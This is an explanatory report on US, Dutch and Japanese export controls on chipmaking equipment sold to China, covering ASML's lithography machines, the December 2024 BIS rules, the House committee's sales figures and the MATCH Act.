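Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement with the United States in Washington on Friday 27 January 2023, in talks led by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, had said only that "the safety and security of emerging technologies" would be on the agenda. After Bloomberg reported a deal, the White House would not add to Kirby's remarks, and the Dutch foreign ministry and Japan's trade ministry declined to comment, according to Dawn's *US secures deal to limit chip exports to China* (2023), a reprinted Reuters story.

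The three governments published nothing because the Dutch and the Japanese feared Chinese retaliation against their companies, according to a person familiar with the talks. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the press report containing this explanation in its briefing *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). The firm adds that, for similar reasons, the two countries chose to write their own measures instead of copying the American rule. CSIS thinks the White House would have very much liked a signing ceremony but gave it up because it took its allies' wish for secrecy seriously.

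Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the governments still had details to settle. It was also more accurate legally, since each government had told the others what it intended to do under its own law and could decide later exactly which machines to cover. Sweden's five secret points of 1951 had worked similarly, except that the Swedes had those points in writing.

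People familiar with the talks told CSIS that the allies had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their firms from backfilling lost American sales. Sources told The New York Times that the agreement covered at least some DUV equipment. According to another report, Japan would place limits on Nikon like those the Dutch planned for ASML.

Allen and Benson tried to deduce the rest from which machines Dutch and Japanese firms made, what the American rule showed about Washington's wishes, and what Dutch law allowed. They concluded that the restrictions probably covered all immersion DUV lithography machines but not the older "dry" ones, which work without the film of water. They also expected the allies to treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned fabs differently, as BIS did.

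Dutch law was the most difficult part. The Netherlands could not use the Wassenaar list, which covered only EUV, and an EU-wide ban needed every member state's consent, so only national measures were left. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation allows a member state to require a licence for unlisted goods that might help make weapons of mass destruction. CSIS suspected that American officials had stressed Chinese nuclear simulations partly to remind the Dutch of this article.

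On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would add national controls on DUV lithography under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows such controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The government must notify the European Commission and the other member states of these controls, and the other member states may then adopt them too. In its letter to parliament, the government doubted that many would do so soon, because few countries had such equipment.

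CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists Schreinemacher's three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first resembles a traditional aim of export controls. The other two made the measure easier to defend as Dutch industrial policy and would have made sense even to a member of parliament who doubted the American account of the Chinese military.

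### The two national rules

Japan's trade ministry, METI, published draft rules on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April. It issued the final version on 23 May, and the rules took effect on 23 July. The Dutch government published its order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

Japan added 23 items to its control list. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* lists eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. The new controls covered products made by Nikon, Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings, among others. Trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura expected little effect on domestic earnings.

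The Dutch order, published in the government gazette, Staatscourant, as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), had only six entries for equipment. One covered lithography machines, two covered deposition tools, and one covered tools for growing crystal layers of silicon. The other two covered EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern in an EUV machine, and the equipment that makes them. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that, since only a handful of Dutch companies made these products.

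The lithography entry needed two tests to separate immersion machines from dry ones and better immersion machines from older ones. The first was the smallest feature a machine can print, calculated as the wavelength of the light times a factor K, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. The entry covers a machine if the result is 45 nanometres or less. The Wassenaar list sets K at 0.35, so an immersion machine with light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 50 nanometres (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35) and needs no licence. The Dutch set K at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure, and the same machine comes out at about 36. A dry machine's aperture cannot exceed 1, so even at the Dutch K its result cannot fall below 48, and it needs no licence.

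The second test was "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an earlier one. A fab that exposes a layer several times needs this accuracy because each set of lines has to fall between the previous ones. The Dutch required a licence only where the error was 1.50 nanometres or less. This covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Allen and Benson were right about immersion and the ban on backfilling, but they did not foresee that the Dutch would exempt some immersion machines.

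Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", and the Dutch government called its step "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune noted that Japan's rule applied to exports to every country and region. The Dutch rule applied to exports to everywhere outside the EU. On paper, Japan therefore controlled sales to far more countries than the United States did.

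The neutral wording did not satisfy Beijing. China's commerce ministry called the Japanese measure an abuse of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). China's ambassador in The Hague told a Dutch newspaper that China "won't just swallow this". At the World Trade Organization, Chinese officials urged the three governments to notify the arrangement formally. The wording may still have helped, since it gave the allies an answer to the charge of discrimination and gave Beijing no published text to attack.

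The remaining differences had more effect on what a Chinese fab could buy. The table compares the rules at the end of 2023. The American rules were stricter on every point except the last.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools for Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Presumption of denial | Licence required, no stated presumption | Licence required, case by case |
| Unlisted tools for the same fabs | Licence required, presumption of denial | No equivalent rule | No equivalent rule |
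| Parts for China's own toolmakers | Licence required for any part on the control list | No general rule | Only parts specially designed for listed machines |
| Servicing | Licence required for parts, software and technology sent to advanced fabs | Software and technology for listed tools | Parts, software and technology for listed tools |
| Named buyers | Entity List | None in the rule | None in the rule |
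| Destinations | China and Macau, then other countries under American arms embargo | All | All outside the EU |

The second row shows the largest gap. BIS's end-use rule covered every American tool sold to an advanced fab, while Japan and the Netherlands restricted only listed items. Even if Lam Research could not sell an unlisted etching machine to SMIC's 14-nanometre fab, Tokyo Electron could offer a comparable one without seeking permission. One American commenter had told BIS that no ally had warned its citizens, as Washington had, that supporting advanced chipmaking in China might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not dispute this.

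The published text is less informative about licensing. CSIS had pointed out that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it, and they had already stopped an EUV sale without refusing the licence. The order also let them be strict with particular buyers. An exporter had to name the end user, officials could ask for the contract and a statement of end use, and the minister could withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

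The Dutch government used its power over export licences within months. ASML had Dutch licences to ship its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines during 2023 and had warned Chinese customers not to expect deliveries of its newer immersion models from 2024. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January, the government had just revoked part of one licence, affecting a small number of customers in China. The Dutch rule therefore did not stop the best immersion machines from reaching China in its first four months, and Chinese fabs made heavy use of the delay.

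In October 2023 BIS also partly eased its limits on servicing by exempting Americans who worked for firms based in the United States or closely allied countries from its restrictions on supporting advanced Chinese fabs with foreign-made items. American engineers at ASML or Tokyo Electron could then service Dutch and Japanese machines again. American toolmakers gained much less, because their own parts and software still needed a licence. In their view, the exemption increased their foreign competitors' advantage.

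The charge that the allies lagged behind is only partly fair. The three rules give good reason to think that the governments had worked from a common list. The Dutch order of June 2023 listed EUV pellicles as 3B001.l, the equipment that makes them as 3B001.m and crystal-growth tools as 3B001.a.4. None of these was among the eleven machines the United States had listed in 2022, but BIS added the same items under the same numbers when it expanded its list in October 2023. It also added three kinds of cleaning tool, one kind of annealing tool and inspection equipment for EUV masks, much as Japan had done in July.

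American firms had needed licences to send such tools to advanced fabs since 2022. For nearly four months, however, a Japanese firm needed a licence to sell a listed cleaning tool to an older Chinese fab, while an American firm did not. BIS also relaxed its policy for listed tools in October 2023, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for fabs that made only older chips.

### The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i

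ASML's two older immersion models, including the 1980i, which can make 7-nanometre chips, had an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. Japan had added machines of this class to its export control list in July 2023, so Nikon needed a Japanese licence to sell one, while ASML did not need a Dutch licence. Nikon could, at least in principle, lose business because of this gap, but American firms could not, since none makes lithography machines.

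Washington closed the gap in controls on immersion machines without the Dutch. On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a control on machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometres. American jurisdiction over a Dutch machine had previously depended on the 25 per cent de minimis threshold for American content. According to one source, the attempt to block the EUV sale in 2019 had failed because of that threshold. BIS now set it at zero for machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if they were to be used to make advanced chips.

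BIS applied the zero threshold only to the class of machines that the Dutch had left out of their controls, not to machines with a smaller error, which the Dutch already licensed. It would give up its claim if the exporting country put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore choose between licensing these sales itself and letting Washington do it. This was a much milder use of extraterritorial power than the pipeline embargo of 1982, which offered European governments no such choice, but it still applied an American rule to Dutch machines sold from the Netherlands.

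The rule took effect on 17 November. After talks with American officials, ASML reported that the rule restricted these models only for "a limited number of advanced production facilities". Other Chinese fabs could still buy them, and the rule had the same weakness as other end-use controls, because a buyer could claim to make older chips.

The Dutch took the offer after ten months. On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, the new trade minister, extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.40 nanometres, effective the next day. She said she was acting "for our safety" because technological developments had made exporting these machines riskier. The official explanation in Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) was that these machines too could help make chips for advanced military uses. That had been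 equally true in June 2023, when the government left them out. The American rule, introduced in between, explains the timing better than any change in the machines.

| Period | Sale to an advanced Chinese fab | Sale to another Chinese fab |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | American licence | No licence |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

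In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML welcomed the change, which it expected to "harmonize the approach" to licences, and confirmed that it would now apply for them to the Dutch government instead of the American one. A Reuters report carried in XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* called the change a practical move that should ease some of the tension between the Dutch and American governments. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips.

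The Netherlands regained the authority to decide by adopting the restriction itself. How much Washington gave up depends on how the Dutch use their discretion. American licence applications for advanced fabs faced a presumption of denial, while the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that applications will be reviewed case by case and that "this is not an export ban". The government expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards, which is very few for a requirement that covers every customer outside the EU. The Dutch rule was stricter for Chinese fabs that make 28-nanometre chips, because ASML now needed a licence to send them a 1980i, which they had previously been able to buy without anyone's permission.

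## Chinese purchases after 2022 and the December 2024 exemptions

By the end of 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all required licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment, yet Chinese fabs were spending far more on foreign machines than before. Many in Washington concluded that allied firms were profiting from American restraint. The fullest figures are in the October 2025 report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which began investigating the five largest toolmakers in November 2024.

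### The House committee's figures

Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five firms' machines and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. This was 39 per cent of the firms' combined revenue, up from about 25 per cent. The table gives China's share of each firm's revenue, from *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), and the full committee's count of sales to "listed" buyers.

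| Firm | China's share of 2024 revenue | 2024 sales to listed buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | 42% | $786 million for the three American firms together |
| KLA | 41% | Included above |
| Applied Materials | 36% | Included above |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | 36% | $2.98 billion |

A listed buyer here is a Chinese company that was on at least one of three American lists at the time of the sale, or a known affiliate of such a company. The lists are the Entity List, a Treasury list of companies in which Americans may not invest, and a Pentagon list of companies with military ties. Only the Entity List restricts exports, so even an American firm did not always need a licence to sell to a listed buyer. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

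Between 2022 and 2024, the American firms' sales to listed buyers fell by 56 per cent, from about $1.8 billion. ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to these buyers more than tripled, to $4.2 billion, and their share of the two firms' Chinese revenue grew by half.

The committee got its data from the toolmakers, assumed it was accurate and did not publish the underlying documents. Lam was slow to cooperate, and in February 2025 the committee publicly criticised it for holding back sales data (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). The firms' financial years differ, so "2024" covers different months for different firms. Applied Materials left out its customers' affiliates and used a list from November 2024 for every year. These problems make the exact amounts uncertain, but they are too small to explain why American sales to listed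 buyers fell by more than half while the other two firms' sales tripled.

### How much of the rise was backfill

Backfilling would produce a pattern like this, but the committee's own figures limit how much of it could have occurred. China's spending with the five firms rose by about $15 billion in two years. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to listed buyers rose by between $2.8 billion and $4.2 billion, or 19 to 28 per cent of the total increase. The rest came from sales to buyers that were on no American list when they bought, or from sales by the American firms.

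ASML accounts for most of the $4.2 billion, and its main product has no American competitor, though the company competes with American firms in smaller lines. Tokyo Electron is the firm that could take American orders. Its sales to listed buyers were $1.23 billion in 2024, so even if all of these sales had replaced American ones, they would account for about 8 per cent of the rise in Chinese spending. Some cannot have replaced American sales, because Tokyo Electron also makes coating and developing tools that American firms do not make.

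The committee's measure is not quite an upper limit on backfilling, because it misses any Japanese sales to advanced fabs that were on no list but that American firms still needed licences to supply. The biggest such case is CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, which the Pentagon added to its list only in January 2025.

PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker that the committee describes as part of Huawei's network of fabs, looks like a clear case of backfilling. It went on the Entity List in December 2022, and it was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of ASML and of Tokyo Electron, but not of any American firm. The committee does not say which tools PXW bought, so lithography and coating machines may account for much of its spending.

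The gap between American and other firms also depends on whether sales made before a buyer was listed are counted. The committee's second count included them, covering sales to all companies on the American lists by February 2025. On that count, Lam and KLA earned 20 per cent of their worldwide revenue from such companies in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 per cent. If only sales to buyers already on a list are counted, the figures are 2 per cent for the American firms and 9 per cent for the other two.

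Relative to their size, American firms were selling about as much as their foreign competitors to the companies that Washington would soon restrict. The American firms stopped when those companies were listed, but their competitors did not have to. In 2024 Lam's sales to buyers already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies listed later rose by more. SwaySure, SiEn and Shenzhen Pengxinxu became major customers of the toolmakers. In October 2024 the committee's leaders accused all three of belonging to Huawei's network, and the Commerce Department listed them that December. The committee suggests that Lam "may have shifted" sales from listed buyers to companies not yet listed, which would have been legal.

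American firms received roughly $20 billion of the $38 billion, according to the committee's percentages. They might have sold more without the rules, but sales of that size do not fit well with the idea that the allies kept a market the Americans had given up.

The American complaint is stronger if it is about existing sales. In the earlier example, country B kept the 10 it already earned whether or not it filled A's gap. ASML's $2.98 billion from listed buyers came mostly from existing sales like these. No American firm lost the orders, but the machines went to companies that the United States was trying to hold back.

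### Stockpiling and older chips

Some toolmakers instead attributed the rise to a backlog. They told the committee that customers outside China had cut their investment in 2023, so the firms filled the gap by shipping Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. This is consistent with the figures, which imply that the five firms' sales to the rest of the world fell by several billion dollars between 2022 and 2024. However, a backlog can explain only a temporary increase.

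The best independent study is Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, November 2024), which uses company accounts and trade data. It found that the three American firms' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are partly estimated). The same was true of ASML and the two largest Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Advantest. If the allies had mainly been taking American business, the American firms' sales should have grown more slowly in China than elsewhere.

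Allen thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs bought early because they expected tighter rules each year. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less while they "digest" the equipment they had. A month later, a Lam executive described similar stocking up. Some of the machines had apparently not yet been installed.

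He also argues that the controls changed what China bought more than how much it bought. Chinese firms could not get the most advanced tools, so they bought tools for older chips, while fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere bought the advanced ones. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, wherever they are made.

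The growth in sales to state-owned companies supports this reading. According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the five firms' sales to Chinese state-owned companies grew from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. That increase is larger than the total increase in Chinese spending, so sales to other customers in China must have fallen slightly. A state that is building fabs as policy will buy tools for ordinary chips whether or not other countries restrict tools for advanced chips.

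CSIS's study compares each firm's total revenue from China, so it cannot show whether backfilling occurred, for example whether a Japanese etching machine replaced an American one in a particular fab. That would require sales data by type of tool and by customer, which the firms do not publish. The explanation that best fits the available evidence is that early buying and demand for older chips caused most of the increase, with some backfilling by Tokyo Electron that the totals would hide.

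American firms had also found a gap in the controls and were supplying China from plants abroad. According to Allen, the three American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA's chief executive made a similar point to investors in 2020, saying that a new rule would affect the tools his company made in California, but that it also had plants in Israel and Singapore.

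Chinese buyers had their own reasons to avoid American suppliers. In 2019, before any significant control applied to it, YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage memory, assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. Chinese customers have since asked both American and foreign toolmakers to keep American citizens out of the supply chain for their orders. A Japanese firm that wins business this way benefits from American policy even if it does nothing to seek the order.

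CSIS analysts disagree about how much of China's shift to domestic chipmaking tools the controls caused. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad and unilateral American rules "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. Allen replies that the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and that research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after them. His argument explains why China wanted its own tools better than it explains when they gained market share. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, and that their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is lower, at just over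 a quarter, but both sources show Chinese suppliers winning orders away from American, Japanese and Dutch firms.

### Immersion machines

Washington cares most about allied sales of lithography machines, and ASML's sales to China were unusually high. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China bought 26 per cent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. It also bought 64 per cent of ASML's older dry machines in 2024.

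The 2023 Dutch rule had a limited effect on ASML's income. The machines it could no longer ship from 2024 had made up about 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese business in 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Chinese orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, but orders for the NXT:1980i, just below the Dutch limit, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

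The newest count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants a ban on all immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, the group estimates that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, though nobody outside the industry knows how many are running. Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i, and two-thirds of that model arrived in two years, about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025.

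Tom's Hardware warns that the yearly numbers cannot be confirmed from ASML's accounts, because the company does not report sales by model and country. The figure for 2024 looks sound, however. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide that year, and the committee's 70 per cent, which is based on ASML's own data, gives about 90, in line with the group's estimate. The group may have used the committee's percentage to produce that estimate.

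The 2025 figure matters more for the dispute between the allies, because by then every NXT:1980i needed a Dutch licence. The Dutch government had expected only a handful of applications a year, but 89 machines are possible because one licence can cover several customers. If the estimate is right, the Dutch approved most of what Chinese fabs wanted to buy, and the new requirement moved the decision from Washington to The Hague without stopping many sales.

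China has since become a smaller part of ASML's business. The shares below are of system (machine) sales. They are higher than the 36 per cent for 2024 in the first table, which is a share of total revenue, including servicing and upgrades. The quarterly figure for July to September 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

| Period | China's share of ASML's system sales |
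|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| January–March 2026 | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 14% |
| July–September 2026 | 23% |

ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) gives this as a share of system sales, while International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives it as a share of total sales. The first reading fits the quarterly figures better.

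China's share is falling partly because sales elsewhere are growing. ASML expects its total revenue to rise by about 36 per cent in 2026, mainly because of demand for AI chips. If its system sales grow at the same rate, a drop in China's share from 33 to 20 per cent would mean Chinese purchases fall by less than a fifth.

The fall in early 2026 was to be expected after years of stockpiling. The rebound is harder to explain. Sales to China rose by 109 per cent from the second quarter to the third, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article. Dassen attributes the demand to ordinary logic chips, memory and new fabs, and expects it to stay strong in 2027 and beyond. The rebound could also be another rush to buy before the MATCH Act passes. Quarterly sales of such expensive machines fluctuate anyway.

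China will need imported lithography machines for some time. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that Chinese firms planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025. China has also reportedly built a prototype EUV machine. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025), the Center for a New American Security thinks the older machines China can still buy are the greater danger.

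### The rule of 2 December 2024

In 2023 Washington used a zero de minimis threshold to bring two ASML models under American control until the Dutch took over. A year later it threatened similar controls on a much wider range of allied tools. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had told allies they were considering the foreign direct product rule if firms such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. In October the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote privately to the Japanese and Dutch governments. They praised both as partners, but warned that joint controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more.

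BIS issued two rules on 2 December. One added 140 companies to the Entity List, and the other put new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The second rule also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms make.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the two foreign direct product rules in the new equipment controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). One was countrywide and covered foreign-made tools bound for China that are useful only for advanced chips. The other covered a much longer list of equipment, including tools for older chips, but only when the buyer or another party to the sale was one of 16 companies that BIS had marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS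 said that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying equipment made outside the United States, and that it wanted to address "foreign availability", its usual term for the problem of backfill.

Both rules can apply to a machine because of a single chip, so an etching machine built in Malaysia falls under American law if a Taiwanese fab used an American tool to make the machine's control chip. BIS had concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in fabs that a seller should presume any chip was made with one. A seller who thinks a chip was made without American tools must investigate before shipping.

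That left a gap for foreign machines containing American-made chips, because those chips are not foreign products. BIS closed it by setting a zero de minimis threshold for foreign machines of the listed types that contain certain American-made chips.

### Who was exempt

The 33 countries on the Bureau of Industry and Security's exempt list include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the other large Western European countries, Canada and Australia. The list also includes Sweden and Switzerland, which had to keep showing Washington in the 1950s that they could be trusted. It leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel.

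The exemption from the countrywide controls covers tools that a company ships from an exempt country, unless the company has a Chinese parent. A country outside the list can get the same treatment by adopting equivalent controls, an offer BIS made to the Dutch in 2023. For sales to the 16 marked companies, whether a tool needs an American licence depends on where it comes from and who owns the seller.

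| Tool shipped from | Seller's parent company | Needs an American licence for the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands or another exempt country | Any except Chinese | No |
| South Korea | Any except Chinese | One category of tools, unless Seoul has an equivalent control |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan or Israel | From an exempt country | The same category |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan or Israel | American, South Korean or other | Nearly all the equipment covered |

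Category 3B993 is important because it includes many of the tools used to make both old and new chips. But the last two rows show that American firms face stricter rules than Japanese ones. A Malaysian factory owned by Lam needs an American licence for nearly everything it might ship to one of the 16 companies, while one owned by Tokyo Electron needs a licence only for tools in 3B993. The rule therefore closed much of the loophole that American firms had used by moving production abroad.

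BIS added a concession for sellers who might lose business to competitors in exempt countries, in effect admitting that its exemptions could cause backfilling. If a foreign machine that needs no licence under the rule does the same job as the one an applicant wants to sell, BIS will consider the application case by case, unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a different review policy.

BIS justified the exemptions by saying that these governments belong to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment. South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar, but the rule does not explain why it is not exempt. Legal authority is also a weak test of whether a government will act. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that gaps between allied and American controls also come from a lack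 of enforcement capacity and willingness.

The text makes an exemption for South Korea depend on equivalent controls but sets no such condition for Japan or the Netherlands. Their condition was political, and both had already adopted countrywide controls after American diplomacy, as the House Select Committee on the CCP notes. Because neither country had matched the controls on named buyers, ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on selling the 16 companies any tool that their own governments did not restrict.

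In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee reviewed them. ASML needed those licences only for goods subject to American export controls, and most of what it sends to China leaves from the Netherlands.

The committee's partial figures to the spring of 2025 suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold slightly less to listed buyers after the December rules than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the drop was a delay or a lasting change. Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's American unit, said the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new regulations, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). He also welcomed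 more coordination between Washington and Tokyo.

Beijing directed its immediate retaliation at the United States, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and restricting graphite, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The exemptions thus let the two allies keep control of their own licensing decisions and, for the moment, stay out of the dispute.

The exemptions are not permanent, because the list of exempt countries is part of BIS's own regulations and the bureau can remove a country by issuing another rule. The list was unchanged in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, but the House committee had already recommended using the foreign direct product rule against allied tools if diplomacy failed.

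## The MATCH Act

The House committee's recommendation soon became a bill. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would require the US government to ask every country that produces important chipmaking equipment to adopt controls like American ones. If a country did not do so by a fixed date, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports.

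Congress stepped in partly because BIS had stopped updating its chip controls. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the Biden administration revised the controls every year from October 2022. But when the bill appeared, the last substantive change dated from December 2024, and the Trump administration had considered relaxing some of the rules.

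### How the bill would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill and rewrote it before the Foreign Affairs Committee voted in April 2026. His rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is the committee version and the best guide to how the bill would work.

The Commerce and State departments, working with the Energy and Defense departments, would have 90 days from enactment to list "key chokepoint" equipment and "key" fabs, and would review both lists every year. A tool is a chokepoint if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state could add others. The equipment list would have to include everything in two existing control categories,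 3B001 and 3B002, and a class of lithography machines in 3B993. The bill drops one of the technical limits for that class, so it would cover machines that 3B993 leaves out.

Parts also count as equipment, and officials would have to consider DUV light sources, lasers, optics, the generators that power some tools, and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with an electric charge.

A facility would count as a key fab if it was any of these:

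- a fab in a country of concern that makes advanced chips;
- a plant belonging to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC that American end-user or end-use controls already covered on 1 January 2026;
- a plant belonging to a toolmaker based in a country of concern.

On the day the bill became law, American diplomats would start asking each supplier country for a countrywide control on chokepoint equipment, with a presumption of denial. They would also ask each country to presume denial for anything going to a key fab and to require a licence for servicing there. The bill's term "allied supplier countries" covers any country that makes chokepoint equipment or parts and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is a US ally. Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics, would probably count.

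On day 240 officials would either certify to Congress that all these countries had adopted the controls or list those that had not. A country could also pass with "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The published Dutch rule would probably fail a literal comparison, because it provides for case-by-case review and the government has said it is not an export ban. But the Dutch could pass without changing the rule by refusing the licences, much as they kept the EUV machine out of China after 2019 without announcing a decision.

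If any country fell short, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its exports. The bill applies to any item that "is or can be made" subject to American export rules. It would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, because it sets the de minimis threshold at zero. The hypothetical $100 million Dutch machine with $20 million of controlled American parts falls below the ordinary 25 per cent threshold, but under the bill one controlled valve would be enough to cover it. A machine with no American parts would still be covered if it contained a chip presumably designed or made with the help of American technology.

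BIS used both devices in December 2024 but exempted 33 countries from the countrywide rule. The bill suggests that Commerce extend control by removing such exemptions, restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American parts, or relying on an existing rule that forbids anyone to service or move goods they know were exported illegally. Commerce could also use other methods.

Servicing at key fabs would then need an American licence. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote help, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a production process. The clause does not name countries, so if one supplier country did not meet the bill's requirements, engineers from the others would seem to need American licences too, until Commerce released them from the requirement. BIS would write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

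Commerce could put off the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if it certified that an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. It could also choose to lift the American controls on a country that later complied. If that country then weakened its rules, including through the way it handled licence applications, Commerce would have to restore the controls within 60 days of learning of the change. An ally would therefore remain under review even after complying.

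The act would expire after five years. BIS's regulations could probably outlive it, since the bureau has its own power to write them, but a later administration would then be free to relax them. ChinaTalk's description of the resulting controls as "almost immutable" is therefore too strong.

The bill would also tighten controls on American firms. By day 240, Commerce would have to put all American chokepoint equipment under countrywide control and restrict exports to every key fab. A separate clause would protect these firms by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice.

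### From the first draft to the committee version

The bill changed considerably in three weeks. The table compares the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the committee version.

| | As introduced, 2 April 2026 | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| First list of tools and fabs | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
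| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
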